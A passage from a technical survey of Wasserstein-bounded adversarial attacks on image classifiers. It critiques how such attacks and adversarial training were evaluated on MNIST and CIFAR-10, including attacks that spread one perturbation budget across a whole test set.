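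The 41% results from the 3 × 3 square, in which the longest move is one pixel diagonally, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Even if all the brightness in the image moved that far, the plan would use only 1.41 of the allowed radius, so a larger radius doesn't help the attacker. The test still kept raising the radius to 1.83, the last value in its schedule. Taking more steps doesn't get around the limit, because every projection builds its plan from the original image, so brightness always ends up within the 3 × 3 square around where it started. A 5 × 5 square allows moves of up to 2.83 pixels, so it doesn't prevent the attacker from using the full radius of 1.83.

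Testing with only 3 × 3 squares could have led someone to report 41% accuracy at radius 1.83 for a network whose accuracy there is actually zero. The attack would have seemed sound because its fault showed only on the defended network, while at high distortion it reduced the undefended network's accuracy to well below chance.

This pattern arises because the restriction rules out the larger changes needed to fool a partly robust network, but still allows the small changes that fool an undefended one. A limit that attackers adopt for speed can therefore widen the gap between defended and undefended networks, which is what the comparison is supposed to measure.

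Limiting moves to the usual 5 × 5 squares might hide something similar. Widening the squares to 7 × 7 made little difference to the 2019 attack, but that attack wasted much of its budget. Wu also used 5 × 5 squares for every attack in the thesis. At a radius of 0.1 this probably restricts the attacker little, since short moves use the least budget. The restriction matters more for large, natural-looking changes. Hu and colleagues note that 5 × 5 squares limit a shift of the whole image to two pixels, so an attacker using them cannot shift an MNIST digit by 10% of its width, or about three pixels.

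### Small Wasserstein balls and sparse changes

The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. It has a simple relation to the Wasserstein distance, because each unit of brightness that moves lowers one pixel and raises another, and so counts at most twice. Different pixels are at least one pixel apart, so the amount moved cannot exceed the transport cost:

$$\sum_j |z_j-x_j| \;\le\; 2\sum_{i\neq j}\Pi_{ij} \;\le\; 2\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij} \;\le\; 2\epsilon\sum_i x_i.$$

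The first step can be a strict inequality because exchanges between pixels can cancel.

For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 1,450 units of brightness, a radius of 0.005 lets an attacker move up to 7.25 units by one pixel, for an ℓ1 change of at most 14.5. The attacker could swap black and white in seven pairs of neighbouring values, which would change 14 of the photograph's 3,072 values. Changing each value by only 2/255 (about 0.008), the ℓ∞ limit, would spread the same 14.5 over about 1,850 values. The provably ℓ∞-robust network's guarantee covers these small changes but not the swaps.

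This suggests an objection to the whole threat model. If a Wasserstein attack at radius 0.005 amounts to large changes in a few pixels, it may be an ordinary sparse ℓ1 attack, and we would learn little about moved brightness from its success. Wu's finding that the exact attack's perturbations are very sparse supports the objection. So do the 5 × 5 squares. Every move inside them is between 1 and 2.83 pixels long, so the amount each unit of moved brightness adds to the Wasserstein distance varies by less than a factor of three.

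An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 14.5 can darken the most useful pixels in one corner of a 32 × 32 photograph and brighten the most useful ones in another. A Wasserstein attacker would need a radius of about 0.22 to move 7.25 units from corner to corner. With a radius of 0.005, it has to find useful pixels close together in the same colour channel, and it gains only from the difference between their effects on the network. Fooling a network under these restrictions is harder than with an unrestricted ℓ1 change of the same size, so success is stronger evidence that the network is vulnerable.

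At larger radii, the comparison no longer holds. At radius 0.5, the bound on the ℓ1 change equals the image's total brightness. An ℓ1 attacker with that limit can turn any image black, leaving no digit for a classifier to recognise. The Wasserstein ball never contains the black image, because total brightness must stay the same. The objection is therefore largely right for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.005 but wrong for MNIST at 0.5.

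It also suggests that ℓ1 robustness would be a better defence than ℓ∞ training for small radii. Since every image in the Wasserstein ball satisfies the ℓ1 bound, a proof of robustness to ℓ1 changes of up to 14.5 would also cover Wasserstein attacks at 0.005 on a typical photograph. Wu mentions work by Tramèr and colleagues on robustness to several ℓp limits at once, and networks of that kind would be good ones to test against Wasserstein attacks. A direct check of the objection would attack the same network at an ℓ1 limit of 14.5 and at a Wasserstein radius of 0.005, then compare which images it misclassifies.

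### Later attacks on ℓp-trained networks

The 2020 attacks were strong enough to settle how much of the 2019 result was real, but neither team published accuracies for an ℓp-trained network. Hu and colleagues show one ImageNet photograph that their attack altered so that an ℓ2-robust network from Engstrom and colleagues misclassified it. One photograph is enough to show that the network is not immune, but not how often it fails. Wu's tables cover undefended networks and networks trained on Wasserstein attacks, and none of them includes an ℓ∞-robust one. (Other researchers have attacked ℓ∞-trained networks by spreading one budget over a whole test set, which is a different threat model.)

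Subramanyam comes closest to the missing test. He ran Hu and colleagues' attack on three MNIST networks, one ℓ∞-robust, one undefended and one he had trained himself. The ℓ∞-robust network is probably the one from the 2019 paper, since both have a clean accuracy of 98.2%. The undefended network's accuracy fell to about 0% by distance 0.5. His own network remained more accurate than the ℓ∞-robust one, by a margin that grew with the distance. He plots the ℓ∞-robust network's accuracy but gives no numbers, so his results show how the networks rank under a strong attack but don't provide a figure to replace the 48%.

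His own attack, which he calls the Sinkhorn or dual-Wasserstein attack, is harder to interpret. It takes a gradient step to reach an image w, then pulls w back using multipliers β from an unbalanced transport problem. At the settings in the paper, the update for each pixel is

$$z_j = w_j - 0.02\,e^{-100\,\beta_j}.$$

The paper has a plus sign, but setting its derivative to zero gives a minus. A minus is also consistent with the paper's report that a lower weight on staying close to w darkens the image. The formula contains no radius; a distance limit of 0.2 appears only in the stopping rule. Nothing keeps the total brightness fixed.

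The attack left 1.7% accuracy on an undefended MNIST network and between 0% and 4.7% on networks trained on Wasserstein attacks. Ordinary ℓ∞ weakness may explain much of this. The text describes the gradient step as a sign step, and ten such steps of 0.02 can change every pixel by up to 0.2. Subramanyam also tested the MNIST networks with an ℓ∞ attack that takes repeated sign steps, at a limit that his table of settings lists as 0.2:

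| MNIST network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.9% | 0.00% |
| Provably ℓ∞-robust | 98.2% | 0.02% |
| Trained on the 2019 Wasserstein attack | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Trained on Hu and colleagues' attack | 92.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained on the Sinkhorn attack | 98.0% | 90.2% |

The networks trained on earlier Wasserstein attacks have almost no protection against this ℓ∞ attack, so robustness to those attacks does not seem to carry over to ℓ∞ changes. The provably ℓ∞-robust network also fails, because the attack exceeds the 0.1 limit that network was trained for. The network trained on the Sinkhorn attack resists ℓ∞ changes very well. Its training used 20 steps, enough to change a pixel by up to 0.4, so it may in effect be an ℓ∞-trained network with a large limit.

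If that reading is right, his comparison under Hu and colleagues' attack is evidence that ℓ∞ training does help against Wasserstein attacks, and that a larger ℓ∞ limit helps more. The reading is uncertain because the pull-back step also changes the images. The figures also need some caution, because one table gives the undefended MNIST network 54.2% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and another gives it 0.00%.

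In *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021) use a different Wasserstein distance, which compares collections of image patches. They cut each image into patches at several scales and ignore where each patch was. The distance is the smallest total ℓ1 difference between patches over all ways of matching one image's patches to the other's. They argue that ℓp limits keep altered images so close to the originals that an attacker may never reach a confident classifier's decision boundary.

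The attack trains two networks against each other. A generator produces altered images, and a discriminator tries to tell patches of these images from patches of the original. One part of the generator's loss penalises patches that the discriminator can recognise as altered, and the other penalises altered images that the classifier still gets right. In one example, the generator turns a photograph of a volcano into images with one or more volcanoes of different sizes and in different places.

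Wang and colleagues do not confine these images to a ball of fixed radius. The internal distance falls during training and ends close to zero on average, but that does not imply a small Wasserstein distance between pixels. For example, if an image 32 pixels wide has a white left half and a black right half, and each half is one patch, swapping the halves gives an internal distance of zero. All the brightness has moved 16 pixels, so the ordinary Wasserstein distance is 16, which is 3,200 times the radius at which the exact attack defeats an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

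## Attacks that spread one budget over the whole test set

"Wasserstein-bounded" has a second meaning in work on adversarial examples. The attacks described so far use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far brightness moves within one image. The other kind uses it to measure how far the attacker has shifted the whole collection of test images. An ordinary norm such as ℓ∞ measures the change to each image, and one budget limits all the changes together.

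Write d_i for the size of the change to image i. As long as every altered image stays closer to its own original than to any other, the distance between the original test set and the altered one is

$$W_p=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\delta.$$

With p = 1 the budget limits the average change, and with p = 2 the root-mean-square change. As p grows, the largest change gets more weight, and at p = ∞ only the largest change matters. This ∞-Wasserstein limit is the usual rule that no image may change by more than δ.

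A limit on the average lets the attacker spend where it pays. Take ten images that a classifier gets right, and suppose that the smallest changes that would make it get them wrong are 2, 4, 6, 10, 12, 14, 20, 20, 30 and 40. A budget of 8 then has these effects:

| What the budget of 8 limits | Condition | Images flipped | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | each change at most 8 | 3 (2, 4, 6) | 70% |
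| The average change | changes add up to at most 80 | 7 (total 68) | 30% |
| The root-mean-square change | squares add up to at most 640 | 6 (total 496) | 40% |

Under the per-image limit, any change the attacker makes to the other seven images is wasted. A shared budget lets the attacker leave the hardest images alone and use their share on easier ones. The root-mean-square version counts large changes more heavily, so changing one image by 20 uses as much of the budget as changing four images by 10.

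The definition treats the test set as a probability distribution, so the attacker may also shift part of an image's probability and leave the rest. With the remaining 12 of the 80 units, the attacker can shift 60% of the eighth image's probability, which reduces accuracy to 24%. Allowing partial shifts makes almost no difference on a test set of 10,000 images.

A formula in Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, shows how the attacker should divide the budget. For a limit on the average change, the highest average loss is

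$$\min_{\psi>0}\ \Big\{\psi\delta+\frac1N\sum_i\max_{x'}\big[L(x')-\psi\,\|x'-x_i\|\big]\Big\}.$$

Here ψ is the penalty per unit of distance, which is the same for every image. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the right value of ψ in the example is 1/20. Flipping an image at distance 14 then incurs a penalty of 0.7, which is less than the loss it adds. The penalty equals the added loss at distance 20 and exceeds it at distance 30. The formula gives an error rate of 8/20 + 0.36 = 0.76, which matches the 24% accuracy above.

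### From gradients to an attack

Nobody knows exactly how far each image is from being misclassified by a neural network, so an attacker has to work from gradients. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) published what they believe was the first attack designed for a shared budget. Earlier papers had used such budgets to motivate training methods, but tested the trained networks with ordinary per-image attacks.

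The attack rests on a first-order formula for the highest average loss V(δ) that a budget δ allows. For a root-mean-square budget with ℓ∞ distances between images, it is

$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon+o(\delta),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i\|g_i\|_1^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where g_i is the gradient of the loss for image i, ‖g_i‖₁ adds up the absolute values of its entries, and o(δ) is an error that becomes negligible for small budgets. Under a per-image limit, the plain average of the ‖g_i‖₁ replaces the root mean square.

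Suppose two images have gradient sizes of 1 and 7. An attack with a per-image limit of δ raises the average loss by 4δ, because the average of 1 and 7 is 4. An attack with a shared budget raises it by 5δ, because their root mean square is 5. To get this extra loss, the attacker changes each image in proportion to its gradient size, the first by 0.2δ and the second by 1.4δ.

Each step of the attack follows the same rule:

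$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\alpha\,\frac{\|g_i\|_1}{\Upsilon}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i).$$

If the root-mean-square change then exceeds δ, the attack shrinks all the changes by the same factor. When the limit applies to each image separately, the fraction disappears and the step is the same as in ordinary ℓ∞ PGD.

The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has its steepest gradients on images that the network already misclassifies, so the attack wastes its budget on them. Bai and colleagues instead used a loss they call the rectified difference-of-logits ratio (ReDLR). It takes the score of the true class minus that of the highest-scoring other class, and divides this margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is the negative of this ratio while the image is classified correctly and zero once it is not, so a misclassified image has no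 gradient and uses no further budget.

### How much accuracy trained networks lose

RobustBench is a public collection of networks trained to resist per-image attacks. Bai and colleagues ran their attack for 50 steps on its CIFAR-10 networks, with a root-mean-square budget of 8/255 for the ℓ∞-trained networks and 1/2 for the ℓ2-trained ones. For comparison, they took RobustBench's own figures for AutoAttack with the same limit on every image. The average accuracies were:

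| Networks | AutoAttack, limit on every image | Shared budget, cross-entropy | Shared budget, unrectified margin loss | Shared budget, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-trained | 57.7% | 61.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| ℓ2-trained | 75.8% | 74.6% | 78.7% | 61.7% |

Sharing the budget therefore caused a further, moderate drop of 12 percentage points for the ℓ∞-trained networks and 14 for the ℓ2-trained ones.

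With an unsuitable loss, the same attack left the same ℓ∞-trained networks with 79% accuracy, far above the per-image result. This can't be their true robust accuracy, because any perturbations within the per-image limit are also within the shared budget.

The loss of accuracy differs widely between networks:

| ℓ∞-trained network | Without attack | Limit of 8/255 on every image | Shared budget of 8/255 |
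|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (TRADES) | 84.9% | 53.1% | 40.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | 86.0% | 51.6% | 29.7% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021, largest network | 88.7% | 66.1% | 59.3% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021, largest with extra data | 92.2% | 66.6% | 48.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023, largest network | 93.3% | 70.7% | 55.2% |

The Gowal and Rebuffi networks are within half a point of each other in accuracy under per-image attacks but 11 points apart under a shared budget. The difference must come from the images that are still classified correctly after a change of 8/255. One network may misclassify many of these at 10/255, while the other may withstand much larger changes. Per-image accuracy at 8/255 alone would not show this difference.

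### The attack probably leaves much of its budget unused

The published figures also allow a rough check on how good the attack is. The TRADES network has per-image accuracies of 79.0%, 71.2% and 53.1% at limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which shows how many images fail at each distance. In units of 1/255, the shared budget allows an average squared change of 8² = 64. The last two rows of this table assume that images go on failing at the same rate beyond 8 as they did between 4 and 8:

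| Distance to error (units of 1/255) | Share of test images | Highest squared change | Budget used, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 6.0% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 2–4 | 7.8% | 16 | 1.2 |
| 4–8 | 18.1% | 64 | 11.6 |
| 8–12 (assumed) | 18.1% | 144 | 26.0 |
| 12–16 (assumed) | 9.7% | 256 | 24.9 |

The first three rows need no assumption. Flipping every image that the per-image attack can flip takes about 13 of the 64 units, which leaves about four fifths of the budget for harder images. On the assumption in the last two rows, an efficient attacker would reduce the network's accuracy to about 25%, but the measured accuracy was 40.1%.

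The attack wastes budget because it moves every correctly classified image that has a gradient, including those that will never be misclassified, and does not pull a misclassified image back to the point where the classifier first fails. An attacker could instead estimate each image's distance to error with an ordinary per-image attack, then perturb the images with the smallest distances first. The accuracies in the two tables of attack results are therefore probably loose upper bounds on accuracy under the strongest attack with the same budget. Bai and colleagues list stronger attacks as future work.

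They also give an estimate from below, which they call a certified bound. If misclassified images have an average loss of W and correctly classified ones an average loss of C, then for small budgets

$$\text{loss of accuracy}\ \lesssim\ \frac{\delta\,\Upsilon}{W-C}.$$

Each new error raises the total loss by about W − C, so limiting the rise in loss also limits the number of new errors. The estimate takes about half a second for 100 images on most networks, while AutoAttack takes minutes. But it holds only as the budget shrinks towards zero. At 8/255 with a per-image limit, the supposed lower bound for some networks was higher than the accuracy AutoAttack had measured. The estimate is useful for comparing networks quickly, but it does not prove robustness at the budgets people normally test.

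### Training against a shared budget

The idea of training against shifts of the whole dataset goes back to Staib and Jegelka in 2017 and to Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Sinha and colleagues replaced the budget with a fixed price λ on squared distance. The simulated attacker then solves a separate problem for each training image:

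$$\max_{x'}\ L(x')-\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2.$$

If λ is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss, this function has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds the true worst case. But Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that, for a neural network, such a λ penalises distance so heavily that the altered images barely differ from the originals, and the training is little different from ordinary training.

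*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the shared budget to fine-tune networks that already resist per-image attacks. The method extends TRADES, which adds to the usual loss a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. It produces the altered images with 20 steps of the 2023 attack.

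The difficulty is that Υ depends on the whole training set and changes whenever the network does. They therefore re-estimated it before each update from a random 10% of the training images. Each batch of 512 images then received a budget of δ·Υ_B/Υ, where Υ_B is the same quantity for the batch alone, so batches with steeper gradients got more. The fine-tuning lasted at most 20 epochs and used only original CIFAR-10 images. These are the best results for each network, with accuracies before and after fine-tuning:

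| Network | Extra data in its original training | Without attack | Limit on every image | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | none | 84.9 → 83.7% | 57.1 → 60.0% | 43.0 → 50.5% |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | none | 86.5 → 85.4% | 60.1 → 62.1% | 43.8 → 53.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | extra photographs | 89.5 → 85.9% | 66.4 → 63.4% | 51.0 → 52.1% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.2 → 88.9% | 70.9 → 68.7% | 53.2 → 58.0% |
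| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.4 → 91.5% | 70.6 → 69.2% | 52.1 → 55.9% |

The two networks trained without extra data gained 7.5 and 9.7 points against shared-budget attacks and also improved against per-image attacks. The other three gained less and lost some per-image robustness. Bai and colleagues say the benefit is smaller for networks trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images, although the two such networks they fine-tuned had 20 million each. The network trained on extra photographs gained the least, 1.2 points, so synthetic data may not be the cause of the smaller gains. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on the small original dataset undoes part of what a network learned from a larger one.

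The gains also depend on the retraining settings. For the TRADES network, retraining only the last layer lowered shared-budget accuracy in all four configurations tested, while retraining every layer raised it in all four. For the Cui network, retraining every layer at the higher learning rate cut shared-budget accuracy to 19%.

More seriously, the test used the same kind of 20-step attack as the training. Even before fine-tuning, accuracy was higher under 20 steps than under the 2023 paper's 50 steps (43.0% versus 40.1% for the TRADES network, and 51.0% versus 48.5% for the Gowal network). Fine-tuning raised the Gowal network's accuracy by less than that difference. The gains of 7 to 10 points are probably partly real, but an attack that first flips the images that need the least budget would test them much better.

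The 2026 work by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues adds little on this point. They noticed that after a perfect attack, swapping the originals assigned to two altered images never reduces the total distance, whereas after an ordinary per-image search it sometimes does. They designed two training methods that prevent this. One allows each image to be replaced by the altered version of another image in its batch, and the other uses a second network to generate altered images that meet the condition by construction. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on every image, models trained with these methods kept 54.5% and 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.3% for ordinary adversarial training and 48.9% for training with a per-image search that penalises distance.

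These attacks perturb each image separately, so the results do not show how well the networks would resist an attack with a shared budget. The explanation for the gain is also doubtful. Two CIFAR-10 photographs typically differ by about 20 in ℓ2 distance, so if training moves images by only about 0.5, trading originals could hardly ever reduce the total distance. The batch method took nearly three times as long to train as the per-image search, and its extra search steps may account for some of the improvement.

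(Birrell and Shen's theorems concern how well the worst-case loss on a training sample predicts the loss on new data. They cite earlier experiments in which a soft limit, free up to a set distance and increasingly expensive beyond it, made networks more robust.)

### Could a real attacker hold a shared budget?

The 2023 threat model assumes an attacker who knows both the network and the distribution of the data. The attacker needs to know very little about the distribution, because the best attack applies the same cut-off to every image, such as "alter this image if a change below 20 will flip its classification". An attacker who sees images one at a time can use this rule, and a sample of similar images is enough to estimate the cut-off.

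It is harder to say what would impose such a budget. A per-image limit stands in for the requirement that a person looking at the image should not notice the change, and leaving nine images untouched does not make the change to a tenth less noticeable. An attacker who needs one particular image misclassified, such as a forged document, also gains nothing from changing other images less.

A shared budget fits better when the attacker is limited by the total amount of change, or when the defender monitors only averages over many inputs. This might apply to someone who uploads thousands of images and needs as many as possible to get past a filter. A shared budget also suits natural changes, such as a new camera, which affect some images more than others. Bai and colleagues link the shared-budget model to performance on unseen data for this reason, but natural changes involve no attacker, so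 a worst-case figure is likely to be far too pessimistic.

The root-mean-square version limits how many images can change conspicuously. With a budget of 8/255, no more than a quarter of the images can change by 16/255 or more, and no more than a sixteenth by 32/255 or more. Turning any photograph plain grey takes a change of up to 0.5 per pixel. If each image needed the full 0.5, the budget would allow only 39 of the 10,000 test images to be turned grey. Destroyed images therefore account for very little of the 12-point loss on RobustBench.

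The experiments measure changes to an image by ℓ∞ or ℓ2, so they don't test resistance to attacks that move brightness between pixels. The definition would also allow the pixel-transport distance instead. An attacker could then move brightness within images and choose which images to use the budget on. On CIFAR-10, even a small average radius might be enough to reduce accuracy substantially.

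## Adversarial training against Wasserstein attacks

The most direct defence against Wasserstein attacks is to train on them. In 2019, Wong and colleagues ran their own attack on each training image for up to 50 steps and updated the network on the result. They increased the radius during the attack and stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image. Wu and colleagues report that the radius ranged from 0.1 to 2.1 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.38 on CIFAR-10.

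In the usual min-max formulation, the attacker searches for the highest loss within one fixed radius. If the attack instead stops at its first success, each image gets its own radius and the trainer does not have to choose one. But the network is then trained on images that are only just misclassified, where the loss is still moderate, and may never be trained on the highest-loss image in the ball.

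The published results looked strong. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 86% accuracy under attack at radius 1, compared with 97% on unaltered digits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 76% under attack at radius 0.1, compared with 81% on unaltered images. Under attacks of the same radii, undefended networks kept 4% accuracy on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10.

Wong and colleagues released these two networks, and Hu and colleagues attacked them in 2020. They started from the 2019 attack, then made its steps larger, then also replaced the sign steps with ℓ2 steps, which move each pixel in proportion to its gradient. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with each radius multiplied by the number of pixels:

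| Radius × pixels | MNIST: 2019 attack | MNIST: larger steps | MNIST: larger ℓ2 steps | CIFAR-10: 2019 attack | CIFAR-10: larger steps | CIFAR-10: larger ℓ2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 82 | 80 | 68 |
| 50 | 100 | 94 | 68 | 82 | 70 | 35 |
| 100 | 94 | 88 | 39 | 82 | 55 | 20 |
| 200 | 91 | 69 | 8 | 81 | 23 | 9 |
| 500 | 83 | 12 | 1 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 0 | 1 | 77 | 0 | 0 |

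(The MNIST entries of 100% cannot be literally right, because the network gets only 97.3% of unaltered digits right. The attack script of Hu and colleagues records the radius at which the network misclassifies each image, so every image probably counts as correct below the first radius tried.)

The 86% accuracy claimed on MNIST is for a radius of 784 on this scale, where the full attack reduces accuracy to about 1%. The conversion is less certain for CIFAR-10, but every plausible version puts the radius for the claimed 76% between 100 and 1,000. The true accuracy at that radius is at most 20%, and at most 9% under the most likely conversion.

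Even the old attack was more effective in this rerun than in the original test. At radius 1 on MNIST, it reduced accuracy to between 71% and 83%, compared with 86% originally.

### Larger steps and better directions

Hu and colleagues conclude that both changes helped the attack and that the new direction brought a significant gain. In their table, the radius determines which change lowers accuracy more. On MNIST at a radius of 200, larger steps lower the network's accuracy by 22 points and ℓ2 steps lower it by another 61. At 500, larger steps lower it by 71 points and ℓ2 steps by another 11. CIFAR-10 has the same pattern at smaller radii. Larger steps lower accuracy by 12 points at 50 and 58 at 200, while ℓ2 steps lower it by a further 35 and 14.

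This makes sense if direction matters most when the budget is small. Almost any large change can fool the network, but an attacker with a small budget has to pick the pixels that matter. At 1,000 on MNIST, the sign steps did slightly better than the ℓ2 steps, leaving 0% rather than 1%.

The experiment did not test ℓ2 steps at the old size, so it does not show what the change of direction would have achieved alone. It would probably have achieved little. Hu and colleagues scaled the two kinds of step to have the same largest change to a pixel, so an ℓ2 step changes most pixels less than a sign step does. The smoothed projection was already removing much of the effect of small sign steps, and it would have had even less to remove with ℓ2 steps.

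### Worse than no training

Wu and colleagues attacked the same two released networks with their exact version of PGD, which works on the transport plan. These are the MNIST results, next to those for an undefended network:

| Radius | Undefended, 2019 attack | Trained in 2019, 2019 attack | Undefended, exact attack | Trained in 2019, exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.5% | 95.0% | 63.4% | 1.1% |
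| 0.2 | 91.2% | 92.4% | 13.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 90.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 86.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

At radius 0.1, the network trained against Wasserstein attacks is far easier to fool than the undefended network. Under the 2019 attack, the two look about equally robust at that radius, and the adversarially trained network looks much more robust at 0.5.

Hu and colleagues' attack had seemed about as strong as the exact attack on undefended MNIST networks, but it is much weaker against the network adversarially trained in 2019. At radius 0.1, it leaves that network with between 39% and 68% accuracy, while the exact attack leaves 1.1%. An attack that is close to the best available on an undefended network can therefore still miss many of the adversarial examples of an adversarially trained one.

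The 2019 attack's weakness was visible even without a new attack to compare it with. When Wu and colleagues ran it on this network with slightly lighter smoothing, accuracy rose from 82.7% at radius 0.3 to 85.2% at 0.4 and 90.5% at 0.5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the attack was plainly failing to find adversarial images that existed.

Adversarial training did help on CIFAR-10 at small radii. At radius 0.001, the adversarially trained network from 2019 kept 72.5% accuracy under the exact attack, compared with 30.3% for the undefended network. At radius 0.005, the accuracies were 42.2% and 3.4%. These radii are at least twenty times smaller than 0.1, the radius at which the claim of 76% accuracy is still wrong.

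It is unclear why the two datasets differ so much. One guess is that the smoothed attack slightly changes nearly every pixel of a photograph, so training on it resembles training against small, widespread changes, which makes a network less sensitive in general. On a digit, the attack mostly smears the strokes, and a network can learn to handle smeared strokes without becoming less sensitive to other changes.

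### How training on a weak attack goes wrong

Let A(x) be the altered image that the attack returns during training. The trainer wants to reduce the highest loss in the ball, but can only reduce the loss on A(x), and

$$L(\theta,A(x),y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}L(\theta,x',y).$$

If the attack is strong, the two sides are close, and lowering one lowers the other. If it is weak, training can lower the left side while the right side stays the same or rises.

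A classifier with two features is enough to show this. Suppose its score is a·u + b·v, where u and v both equal 1 in the original image, and its answer is right as long as the score is positive. The attack used in training can only lower u, but another attack, which the trainer does not have, can lower v.

| Weights | Drop in u that causes an error | Drop in v that causes an error |
|---|---|---|
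| Before training: a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After training: a = 0.2, b = 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.25 |

Training shifts weight from u to v because the attack never changes v. The classifier now seems two and a half times as robust when tested with the same attack, but the smallest change that fools it has shrunk from 2.0 to 1.25. The MNIST network likewise scores better against the training attack and worse against every stronger attack.

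The trained network failed against the exact attack at a distance of 0.1, although it must have seen plenty of training images farther than that from the originals, so the closeness of those images is unlikely to explain the failure. On MNIST, the 2019 attack used only 0.110 of a budget of 0.5. At the same proportion, a training image made at a nominal radius of 2.1 would be at a distance of about 0.46. Many training runs must have reached the larger radii, because the trained network resisted the 2019 attack on most digits up to radius 1. But the network had not seen the kind of change that the exact attack makes, which is a few large moves between well-chosen pixels.

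Wu and colleagues also describe the network as overfitted to its training attack. Hu and colleagues compare it to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained on a one-step attack learns to resist that attack but loses its resistance to attacks with more steps. Their evidence is indirect. At large radii, the 2019 network did better under the 2019 attack than a network they had trained on their own, stronger attack. A larger network did not close the gap, so lack of capacity probably does not explain it.

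### Training on stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues trained new networks with their Frank-Wolfe attack, which they chose for its speed. On MNIST they used a fixed radius of 0.3 and 40 rounds of the attack per image, and on CIFAR-10 a fixed radius of 0.005 and at most 30 rounds. They then tested old and new networks with three attacks:

| Network | Radius | 2019 attack | Exact PGD | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
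| MNIST, trained in 2019 | 0.5 | 86.5% | 0.6% | 39.6% |
| MNIST, trained on Frank-Wolfe | 0.1 | 94.9% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| | 0.3 | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| | 0.5 | 90.5% | 59.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained in 2019 | 0.005 | 81.5% | 42.2% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank-Wolfe | 0.001 | 82.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| | 0.005 | 81.8% | 56.8% | 62.6% |

The change in training raised accuracy under the worst of the three attacks from 0.6% to 59.7% on MNIST at radius 0.5, and from 41.2% to 56.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.005.

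Wu and colleagues used the released versions of the weaker networks instead of retraining them, so the old and new networks differ in their training radii as well as in the attack. On CIFAR-10, the smallest radius in the 2019 training was 0.01, twice the largest radius in this test, while the new network was trained at exactly the test radius. This mismatch may explain some of the 15.6-point gain. On MNIST, the 2019 radii cover the whole test range, and the 59-point gain is too large to attribute to the difference in radii. Retraining with the 2019 attack at the same fixed radii as the new networks would separate the effect of the attack from that of the radii.

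The new networks also show some signs of overfitting to the attack used to train them. Frank-Wolfe was one point stronger than exact PGD at radius 0.005 against the CIFAR-10 network trained in 2019, but 5.8 points weaker against the network trained on Frank-Wolfe.

Two other details suggest that 59.7% and 56.8% are loose upper bounds. On MNIST, exact PGD reduced the new network's accuracy to 44.6% at radius 0.5 before the repair step that brings pixels back into range. An attack that respected the pixel limit throughout its search might avoid some of the 15-point rise in accuracy that the repair causes. On CIFAR-10, Frank-Wolfe reduced accuracy to 63.9% before the repair and 62.6% after it. Frank-Wolfe must have missed the worst images before the repair, because the repair only restricts which images are allowed and could not have strengthened an attack that had already found them.

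Wu and colleagues tried to train on MNIST at larger radii of 0.4 and 0.5, but the training collapsed. They do not say why. At 0.5, some digits may be close to turning into others, but the optimisation itself can also cause a collapse.

Hu and colleagues also retrained models, with 100 passes through the data on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10, and with radii that grew from 0.1 to 10. To save time, they stopped the projection once it was within 0.1 of the allowed transport cost and within 10% of the right total brightness. Taken literally, this tolerance lets a training image at radius 0.1 use up to twice the allowed transport cost, which does not harm the defence.

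| Radius × pixels | Without attack | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, retrained | 92.8% | 81% | 67% | 41% | 14% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 84.4% | 52% | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

At 200, the networks trained in 2019 had only 8% and 9% accuracy under this attack, so both retrained networks are a large improvement by this measure. As expected, the MNIST accuracy falls steadily as the radius grows, reaching 1% at a radius of about 2.

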